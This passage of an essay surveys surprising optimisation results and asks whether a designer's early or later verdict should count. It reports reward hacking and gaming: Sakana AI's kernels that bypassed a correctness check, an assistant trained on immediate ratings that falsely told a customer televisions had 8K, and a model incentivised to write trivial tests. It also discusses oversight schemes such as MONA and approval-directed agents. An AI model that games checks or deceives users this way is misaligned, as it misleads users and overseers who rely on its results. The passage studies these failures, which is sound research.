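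William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules known as buckyballs. The search algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model allowed. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's side asked why the model had not ruled this out. After the physicists patched their model, the algorithm found another impossible arrangement. Both results exposed real gaps in the model, but the physicists wanted carbon structures, and they ended the collaboration.

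Adrian Thompson's circuit is harder to classify as a bug or a solution. Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip so that it could distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. When he investigated how, he was surprised to find that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Disabling components that weren't connected to the main circuit should have made no difference, but it made performance worse. The circuit was apparently using subtle electromagnetic coupling with those components.

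Lehman and colleagues count this as a valid solution, which is fair if the aim was to see what evolution can do with real hardware. A manufacturer who needed the same circuit to work on a thousand chips would reasonably reject it. The task of distinguishing two frequencies doesn't settle which judgment is right, because it doesn't specify on which chips or at what temperatures the circuit must work.

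Two biology students dismissed their own results until colleagues explained why they were interesting. One of them, Carole Knibbe, was using Aevol, a simulation of evolving genomes, to study the order of genes, but had found nothing statistically significant about it. She told the bioinformatician Laurent Duret that her only clear result was trivial, namely that the sizes of both the coding and non-coding parts of the genome varied with the mutation rate. Duret told her that the non-coding result was new, since existing theory predicted the effect only for the coding part. This changed the direction of Knibbe's work and eventually led to a more general mathematical model of genome size.

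A master's student named Frénoy used the same system to study genes that benefit an organism's neighbours but harm the organism itself. When the researchers increased this harm, most populations quickly lost the genes, but some consistently kept them. In those populations the genes often overlapped with essential ones, so few mutations could remove them without damaging the essential genes too. Frénoy had never heard of overlapping genes and thought they were probably an artefact of the simulation until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that they exist in nature.

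In both cases approval came after an explanation, but the explanation consisted of biological facts that the students could look up, so there is little reason to call the approval manufactured. Knibbe also changed her question when she changed her verdict. Her result answered the new question well, but it did not make the simulation succeed at its original purpose of explaining gene order.

### What the anecdotes leave out

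These stories show that reversals happen in both directions, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues advertised on mailing lists, picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and made the contributors co-authors. The contributors therefore chose which of their own experiences to report and had some incentive to tell a good story. They were often the only witnesses to their initial judgment, and some were describing events from more than 20 years earlier. Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise, and warn readers that hindsight bias may make the surprises seem obvious. But experimenters who report their surprise reliably can still be biased about whether a solution was legitimate.

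The method also misses every mistake that nobody discovered. A researcher who mistakes a good solution for a bug, "fixes" it and never finds out has no story to submit. This could easily have happened with Frénoy's result. Exploits that nobody caught are also missing from the collection.

Lehman and colleagues also chose their categories after reading the submissions, and the boundaries are loose. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. The search took five times as long as before because a bug had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by slowly turning its elbow away and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The collection lists this example under unintended debugging because it revealed the bug. But it could also be listed with the elbow-walking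 robot as a valid solution, since the arm did what its designers wanted without the motor they had meant it to use.

Studies that record every run avoid some of these problems. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), for example, analyses thousands of attempts by three leading AI models to optimise code, and uses a separate set of tasks to check whether higher scores reflect real improvements. Such studies can measure how often agents exploit a score, but they won't record a designer's first impression unless someone asks the designer for it.

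### Gravitational-wave detectors that looked ridiculous

More recent reversals come from physics, where a different search program raised a similar problem. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space by sending laser light up and down two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for better detector designs.

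Krenn and colleagues began with a general grid of mirrors and beam splitters that can represent a vast range of detectors, depending on its settings. A grid three cells wide has up to 187 settings. Their program, Urania, kept a pool of candidate designs, improved many of them in parallel by small adjustments, and removed parts that had no effect. It rewarded sensitivity across a chosen band of frequencies and penalised laser power that would damage the equipment. For a fair comparison, they also optimised the settings of Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors, for each band. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, they had some 50 designs that outperformed the optimised Voyager. The best broadband design was up to 4.2 times as sensitive.

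Rana Adhikari had led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025), he recalls that the program's designs at first had no symmetry or beauty and were "just a mess". He says that even after the team had simplified them, he would have told a student who proposed one, "No, no, that's ridiculous." The team needed months to understand what the program had done. One design circulated the light through an extra three-kilometre cavity, probably using a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari now estimates that LIGO would have been 10% or 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known of these ideas.

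Adhikari therefore had both simulated results and a physical explanation that other physicists can examine. But the simulations had weaknesses. When Krenn and colleagues scored designs at too few frequencies, Urania produced "pathological solutions" with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies, which they avoided by using 100 frequencies. They also found that some of the simplified designs would have unacceptable thermal noise, caused by random motion in the mirror coatings, so they raised the minimum cavity length from 10 cm to 5 m and optimised again. They say that questions such as how to control the detectors and how much light loss the detectors can tolerate still need detailed study. Adhikari was thus partly right to suspect that something was wrong, but the faults were unrelated to the designs' lack of symmetry.

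Mario Krenn had a similar experience with a smaller experiment. His student Soren Arlt used a program called PyTheus to look for a way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, even when far apart. The program's design looked nothing like the one that Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues had devised in the early 1990s, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was "convinced that it must be wrong". His team then confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that it would work. In December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked as intended.

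### Sakana AI's faster code

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced results that it soon partly retracted. Its AI CUDA Engineer combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company compared their speed with that of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the announcement as claiming speed-ups "as high as 10—100x". The technical paper from Sakana AI (2025) reports a median speed-up of only 1.52 times on the 186 tasks that the system improved, but gains of 50 times or more on a few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

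According to Import AI, a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had used a memory exploit to avoid the correctness check. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one such trick, in which a kernel computes nothing and the checker reads its "output" from memory that already holds the right answer. Sakana AI confirmed the exploit and apologised in a statement that now appears above the news story *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report quotes the chief executive, David Ha, as saying the system "cheated" and the real improvement would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". The developers had publicly endorsed the results before an outsider showed them the problem.

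In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues reported in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that a newer system the company ran on 200 of the tasks achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times once they excluded tasks with flaws such as an inefficient baseline or outputs that barely varied. Neither of their two examples of exploits is as clear-cut as skipping the correctness check.

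One kernel multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one, 51 times faster than PyTorch. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, so each entry of the answer needs only one multiplication:

C(i, j) = a(i) · B(i, j).

The kernel multiplies a diagonal matrix with N rows by an ordinary matrix with M columns using N · M multiplications. Treating the diagonal matrix as an ordinary one takes N² · M, nearly all of them by zero. The kernel's method is correct and faster, but Lange and colleagues object that the PyTorch baseline was needlessly slow. In February the company had presented the same operation as one of its successes. The kernel is a legitimate solution if the aim is fast code, but it becomes an exploit when used to show that AI can outdo well-written code.

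The other kernel, 124 times faster than PyTorch, takes advantage of a task that, near its end, applies a function called softmax to a single number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, so for a list of one it always gives

eˣ / eˣ = 1.

The kernel writes in the 1 and then carries out the two short remaining steps, applying another function and multiplying by a scaling factor. Because 1 is the right value for every x, the kernel would pass an exhaustive test like the one Hodjat's program passed. The fault lies in the task, which requires a long calculation whose result does not depend on the input.

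Other researchers still use Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels, with precautions. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) take the fastest correct kernel for each task and have a language model check it for gaming, moving on to the next fastest if it fails. For their own kernels, they also calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do the required work, and reject any kernel that beats this limit by more than 10%. Feldt had relied on his own sense of what was too good to be true, whereas this test uses a calculated limit. It cannot catch a kernel that skips part of the work but stays within the limit, so they also give the language model a description of the work the kernel should be doing. They found that without all this screening, their reported speed-ups would have been inflated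 by as much as 1.9 times.

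## The view that the better-informed, later verdict should count

People often judge surprising solutions before they know enough to do so. If their first verdicts had been final, Move 37 would still count as a blunder, Hodjat's team would have tried to repair a correct program, and Adhikari would have thrown away promising detector designs. One response is to treat every early verdict as provisional and let the designer replace it as she learns more.

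A designer who follows this rule will sometimes become stricter, as Schoenauer's team did about its rock layouts and the physicists in Lausanne did about their plasma controller. If their first verdicts had stood, each team would have kept a bad solution. The rule also fits the definition of reward hacking that Farquhar and colleagues use, which relies on the judgment of a designer who understands the solution.

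Decision theory offers a more general argument. Suppose the designer has to choose an action a, such as accepting or rejecting a solution, and U(a) measures how well the choice serves her. Suppose too that she could first learn some further fact X at no cost. Then

E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | X) ] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)].

The left side is the value she can expect if she learns X before choosing, and the right side is the value she can expect if she chooses straight away. The left side can't be smaller, because she is free to ignore X. This holds even if first verdicts are usually right. But it assumes that she draws the correct conclusions from X and that her aims stay the same, and either assumption may be false for real designers.

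### Rating advice after the results are in

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the later verdict into the training of AI assistants. Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People usually give this feedback as soon as a conversation ends. That is too early for a shopping assistant, because the value of its advice depends on what the customer then buys and how the purchase turns out.

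Liang and colleagues define the customer's utility as the sum of her rewards after the conversation:

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), with t running from k to k + N.

Here k is the moment the conversation ends, and N is the length of the period that follows. The reward r depends on the state of the world s, the customer's action a, and her preferences θ. γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

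Now let EU(s, z) be the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she leaves the conversation in state of mind z. Her state of mind includes her beliefs and determines what she does next. Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of averaging EU over the possible states of the world:

foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the customer's own belief, b(s | z);

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from a world model's belief, P(s | w).

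A world model predicts what will happen from the information it has, w, and the designers can leave the conversation out of w. In both cases, the assistant can influence z and therefore what the customer buys. In the foresight value, z also determines what she believes about the goods, so an assistant can raise that value by making her too optimistic, even if she ends up worse off.

One of their examples involves a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three sets on offer has. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of them did, while one trained with hindsight said that none did. In the experiments, buying nothing has a true utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable item has a utility of −1. The utility of a suitable item is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so it is at most 1. After the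 honest answer, the customer buys nothing and both expects and gets 0. After the false answer, the customer expects up to 1 but gets −1. The false answer therefore earns a higher rating than the honest one if the customer rates it immediately, but a lower one if the customer rates it after delivery.

Waiting for real customers to suffer consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. A large language model played a customer who consulted the chatbots of two shops and then chose one of three products or none. In ordinary RLHF, the simulated customer compared the two services right after choosing. In the hindsight version, the customer first learned the simulated outcome of the choice, for example whether the chosen television had the right resolution, and then compared the services. The customer learned a limited set of facts under "partial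 hindsight", much as a real buyer would, and all of them under "oracle hindsight".

They used this procedure in three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. For each conversation a program made up three options, each with a price and eight features. Each feature could be present, absent or unspecified, so a category had 3⁸ = 6,561 possible combinations of features. The chatbot could see all this information, but the customer had to ask for it.

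The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting, trained on 10,000 of them, and tested on 1,200 further examples. They trained assistants with two methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO fits a reward model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to maximise its score. DPO adjusts the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

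In the marketplace, Llama-2-7B trained by PPO on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average true utility was −0.71, so its customers would have been better off buying nothing. With partial hindsight, the rating fell to 0.41 and true utility rose to 0.18. In restaurant and course advice too, immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility. The effects of training also carried over to other tasks. Training Llama-3-8B on immediate marketplace feedback lowered its score on a test of truthful question answering from 0.41 to 0.38, whereas training with hindsight raised it to 0.52.

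### What the human participants thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained by DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the two assistants about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used these choices to calculate a rate of regret.

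| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' first ratings hardly differed, although one left its customers much worse off. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility. The second ratings clearly differed between the assistants. Between ratings, the customers had learned one relevant fact, but their aims had not changed, because the researchers had assigned the requirement. This is good experimental evidence that a later verdict can be more accurate.

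However, this evidence is about a simple case, in which the requirement was explicit and the experimenters knew for certain whether a product met it. Designers looking at a strange gravitational-wave detector have neither advantage. Also, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so an assistant would not have lost approval by wrongly talking someone out of a good purchase.

The training relied on a simulated customer, and Liang and colleagues checked separately whether its preferences resembled those of people. In ten scenarios, with 30 participants judging each, the model always preferred the shop that most participants preferred. It also made the same choices as participants 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but with only ten scenarios tested, the model could still disagree with people on a fair number of the 11,000 comparisons.

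The later verdict also missed some false advice. In a case that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. The paper describes this as withholding information, though the statement was false. The customer would have found the racks as promised and, having learned nothing about B, would have had no reason to complain. By the paper's own measure, the purchase was worth 770 / 950, or about 0.81, instead of 1.

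### Outcomes and the system's own account of them

In this method, the outcomes shown in hindsight are produced independently of what the assistant said. The advice influences which television the customer buys, and so which outcome the customer sees, but it can't change whether that television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that the method therefore tolerates a mediocre world model. The model's errors don't depend on the assistant's words, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to distort its predictions. When they replaced the large world model with the assistant's own much smaller one, true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

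This protection would disappear if the assistant wrote the report on how the purchase had gone. Training would then reward flattering reports for the same reason it rewarded flattering advice. The results therefore support approval given after the outcome, but not approval based on the system's own explanation. Even with independent outcomes, the evaluator still remembers the conversation and can be swayed by it on any point the outcome does not cover.

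Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight approaches the ideal verdict as the evaluator sees further ahead. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, stopping after N steps changes the difference in utility between two assistants by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, total utility cannot exceed 10. The bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50, so an evaluator who judges too soon can still be badly wrong. The proof also assumes an idealised evaluator who compares the rewards of two histories and makes only random mistakes, which are rarer when the difference is large. Such an evaluator cannot misjudge a decision merely because she knows how it ended, but real people do, and this is the main objection to later verdicts. Farquhar and colleagues have a separate worry, that rewarding outcomes can reinforce plans no overseer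 understands.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic experiments from 1975. Students in Israel read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four had false information.

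Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the estimated chance of a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. False reports also raised estimates. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told nothing. The reported outcome also changed which facts students considered important. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to the statement that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses than those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

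In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. The average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, people guessed the estimates of other students who did not know the outcome, and attributed much of their own hindsight to those students. In a related study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. For events they believed had happened, they later remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had.

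A designer who learns that an odd solution worked may therefore find the arguments for it more obvious than they were, and may remember her first verdict as milder than it was. She may then learn too little from having been wrong. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* already contains this warning, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the result as overconfidence, since people who find the past unsurprising are poorly prepared for future surprises. This partly favours later verdicts, because designers who tend to forget how poor their first impressions were probably trust their next ones too much.

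Hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a mean difference of 0.39 standard deviations. With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close.

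FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In 2025 Seda and colleagues failed to find the effect and concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Given the two meta-analyses, hindsight bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend a good deal on the task.

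Praising Move 37 because a win followed it is a different error, outcome bias, which can occur even when the result reveals nothing about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated this bias by telling subjects the exact probabilities the decision maker had known. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, 20 students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

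Across all the pairs of cases in that experiment, the successful version scored 0.70 higher on average. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored it, yet all four had rated the successes higher on average.

Other experiments used gambles, where nobody could suspect the decision maker of having secret knowledge. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, subjects were told how the gamble would have turned out, and they rated his choice at 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

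The last experiment showed that outcome bias can lead people to trust the worse decision maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. A red card from the unknown deck was a reason to stay with it, and a black card was a reason to leave. A classmate who lost both draws therefore had a better reason to switch than one who won both. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

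Replications of the bypass case have found a strong effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran it with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of successes and failures differed by 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, and by 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes the same problem, with average ratings of 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The operation that failed apparently had the lower stated risk, 2% against 8%, so people gave the better decision the lower rating.

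### AI systems that learn the wrong lesson from bad luck

AI systems increasingly judge their own work and that of other AI systems, and they can make a similar mistake. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 models on 256 invented tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. In a log of past runs, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The model wrote a lesson from a scripted previous run, in which an agent used one of the tools and the experimenter set the outcome. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the scripted run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

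After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse one in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The failure should have had almost no effect on their choice, since one more failure lowers the success rate of a tool with 270 successes in 300 runs from 90% to only 89.7%. The effect was 4.2 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent and 18.1 points when it did not. Without that statement, a cautious reader might have suspected a new fault, so only the 4.2-point figure measures a clear error.

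The lesson noticeably changed the choices of six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but its effect on the five models from Anthropic and OpenAI stayed below 10 points. A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect on the panel as a whole. In this experiment, judging by results mainly caused models to abandon a good choice, which is the mistake that later verdicts are supposed to correct.

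Telling the models to judge the decision only by what the agent had known beforehand reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. A more neutral instruction, which let them write that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Nakayashiki also cites a study by Almeida and colleagues in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility. This is a concern for training methods like that of Liang and colleagues, where a language model gives the later verdict. However, their simulated customers had little opportunity to make this error, because they were asked which service had been better for them, not whether the advice had been reasonable at the time.

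### When an outcome is good evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who lacks relevant information the decision maker had can reasonably infer something about the decision from its result. Their subjects had all of that information, but many judges do not. They add that such inferences are especially reasonable when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. An assistant trained to maximise its ratings has such a motive.

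Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. If a decision was either good or bad, then after a success

odds(good | success) = odds(good) × P(success | good) / P(success | bad).

In the bypass case, the patient had a 92% chance of survival whether or not operating was wise. The fraction is 0.92 / 0.92 = 1, so his survival should not change the judge's opinion. In the television case, the customer could not inspect the sets, and a purchase was far more likely to turn out well if the advice was honest. The fraction is well above 1, so the outcome should count for a lot. Most designers fall between these cases because they can examine part of a solution themselves. They should use the outcome only for what it adds to that examination.

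Repetition helps as well, because luck averages out. Fischhoff accepts that someone who has seen four indistinguishable wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should raise the estimate of a Gurkha victory after hearing of another. If a solution succeeds with probability p in independent trials, the standard error of its measured success rate after n trials is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The Lego-stacking arm succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Move 37 was played in a single game, so it has no comparable average.

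Averaging can make even a biased judge useful. Suppose an evaluator always gives 0.85 to an operation that succeeds and −0.05 to one that fails, whatever the risk. Her average rating will be 0.78 for an operation that kills 8% of patients and 0.58 for one that kills 30%. She is a poor judge of any single decision, but over many cases she still ranks the safer policy higher. Training averages thousands of ratings, so outcome bias does less harm there than when a designer reviews one remarkable solution. But a gap of 0.2 on a seven-point scale is small when one operation kills almost four times as many patients, and an assistant could easily offset it by being charming.

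People can also learn from outcomes while misremembering what they used to think. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes earlier experiments by Groß and colleagues, in which people who learned the true values for some objects recalled their own earlier estimates as more accurate than they had been. The same people also became better at estimating new objects. A designer could therefore misremember her first verdict and still be right in her later one. Her present accuracy matters more than her memory when deciding whether to use a solution. But the false memory makes it much harder to judge whether she or the system had good reasons at the time, so a written record of the first verdict would help.

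More trials do not correct a faulty measurement, and Feldt's simulator would have given the same destructive brakes perfect scores every time. The same problem limits the argument that an assistant has no incentive to distort its world model. Feldt's evolutionary search could not alter the simulator either, yet its solutions scored well because of the overflow. If a world model consistently overrated some kind of product, training could teach an assistant to recommend that product without any deception. Liang and colleagues' result with the smaller world model suggests that ordinary inaccuracies do limited damage in simple shops, but it does not rule out a systematic error that a stronger optimiser would find.

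Outcomes can also fail to show the harm, as with the stable plasma in Lausanne. Rare accidents may never appear in the trials. If a solution fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing no disaster in 1,000 trials is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A later verdict based on those trials could miss the most important fact about the solution, even though it would rest on more facts than the first verdict.

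Seeing more outcomes cannot settle whether the later verdict should count if the system has changed what the judge wants. Liang and colleagues keep the preferences θ fixed in both of their definitions, which is reasonable for a customer who needs an 8K television both before and after the conversation. But Alice's preferences did change, because her health assistant soothed her until she was content to eat badly. She would approve of the assistant even after seeing every consequence, and so would a thousand customers like her. Asking what she would want if she were fully informed, as some philosophers propose, is not enough unless they can also say whether the assistant was informing her or changing what she wants.

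## The view that only approval given before the outcome should count

Another way to guard against unreliable verdicts is to ask for the designer's approval before there is any outcome. Nobody can then mistake a lucky decision for a wise one, and a system cannot win approval with results that merely look good. But the designer has to see the merit of a solution in advance, which most of the experts watching Move 37 failed to do.

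### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a system of this kind in 2014. In his essay, which is online as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. For each possible action a, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and then takes

the action a with the highest E[Hugh's rating of a].

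Hugh seldom has to rate anything, because Arthur relies on predictions of his ratings. Christiano contrasts Arthur with an agent that picks whatever action best achieves a goal.

An action goes ahead only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits how good the actions can be. Two years before Move 37, Christiano illustrated this problem with chess, where the best player makes moves that are actually good, whatever Hugh thinks of them.

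To raise the limit, he suggests giving Hugh assistants, powerful computers and far more time than a real decision allows. Hugh could also rate small internal decisions, such as which line of play to explore next, instead of the final move. AlphaGo's programmers did something similar when they chose its search rule. They could see why the program should spend more simulations on moves with good results, although they could not judge Move 37 itself.

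Christiano expects mistakes in such a system to do limited harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do mediocre work but will not aggressively pursue the wrong goal. Christiano concedes that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent that maximises approval might find those actions.

Hugh's ratings can also mislead Arthur when Hugh knows more than Arthur does. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for stopping, so Arthur drives. Christiano would have Hugh rate the decision by what Arthur could have known, or make the ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. For example, Hugh could give 0 for driving onto a doomed bridge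 but 0.999 for stopping needlessly. Arthur then expects about 0.999 for stopping and 0.99 for driving, so Arthur stops. Baron and Hershey's students judged a physician's decision by a death nobody could have foreseen, which is the error Hugh has to avoid.

Christiano includes "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources Hugh might hypothetically use, but the training method later developed from his idea rules it out.

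### Training one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues call their method MONA, for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It changes how an agent learns from rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximise the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …,

where γ again discounts later rewards. Later rewards count towards earlier actions, which is how agents learn to plan. It is also how they learn to take an early step whose only use is to make a later reward easier to collect.

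MONA drops every term after the first. An agent trained on immediate reward alone would be useless at many long tasks, so the overseer adds a reward for how helpful the action seems for what comes next:

r_MONA(sᵢ, aᵢ) = rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's predictions rather than from later outcomes.

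Advance approval works only if it does not depend on the observed consequences of the action. Within that limit, the overseer can write a rule by hand, score actions herself, train a model on human scores, or have an AI system apply written principles. During training she could even commission a research project on a single action, so advance approval can be much more considered than a first verdict. Fan Hui came to approve of Move 37 during the game, so a patient overseer might have approved it too. But Fan was partly deferring to AlphaGo's record. An overseer who approves actions because the agent usually wins is relying on outcomes again, and would also approve its blunders.

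MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, where the undesired result takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, a chart of which quantities affect which, to prove how MONA changes an agent's incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if its action can affect that quantity and, through it, something that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive to control the current state and reward and all later ones. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate state, rᴵ and rᴬ.

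The agent therefore still has an incentive to influence rᴬ, for example by making a human rater expect too much of an action. If the agent explains itself first, as Farquhar and colleagues allow, single-step hacking becomes more likely, because the explanation is part of the action and training reinforces whatever wording raises approval. To counter this, they propose keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and combining MONA with other safeguards.

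The proof also does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent may stumble on the set-up for a long hack because it happens to earn a good immediate reward, or the agent may have learned goals of its own from other training. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create.

### Experiments with easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the correct output. Then it wrote a program, which was rewarded for the share of those tests it passed. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but, by design, not for how much of the problem they covered. This omission stood in for work that an overseer can only partly check. The researchers used 649 problems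 for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. They also told the model to be a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning counted the program's later success toward the reward for writing the tests. Suppose a program passes every test in a valid but trivial set and only 60% of those in a valid, thorough set. Test-writing had a weight of 0.1, so, ignoring smaller terms, the trivial tests are worth 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 under ordinary training and the thorough ones 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Under MONA both are worth 0.1, which removes the model's incentive to write trivial tests but doesn't give it one to write thorough tests.

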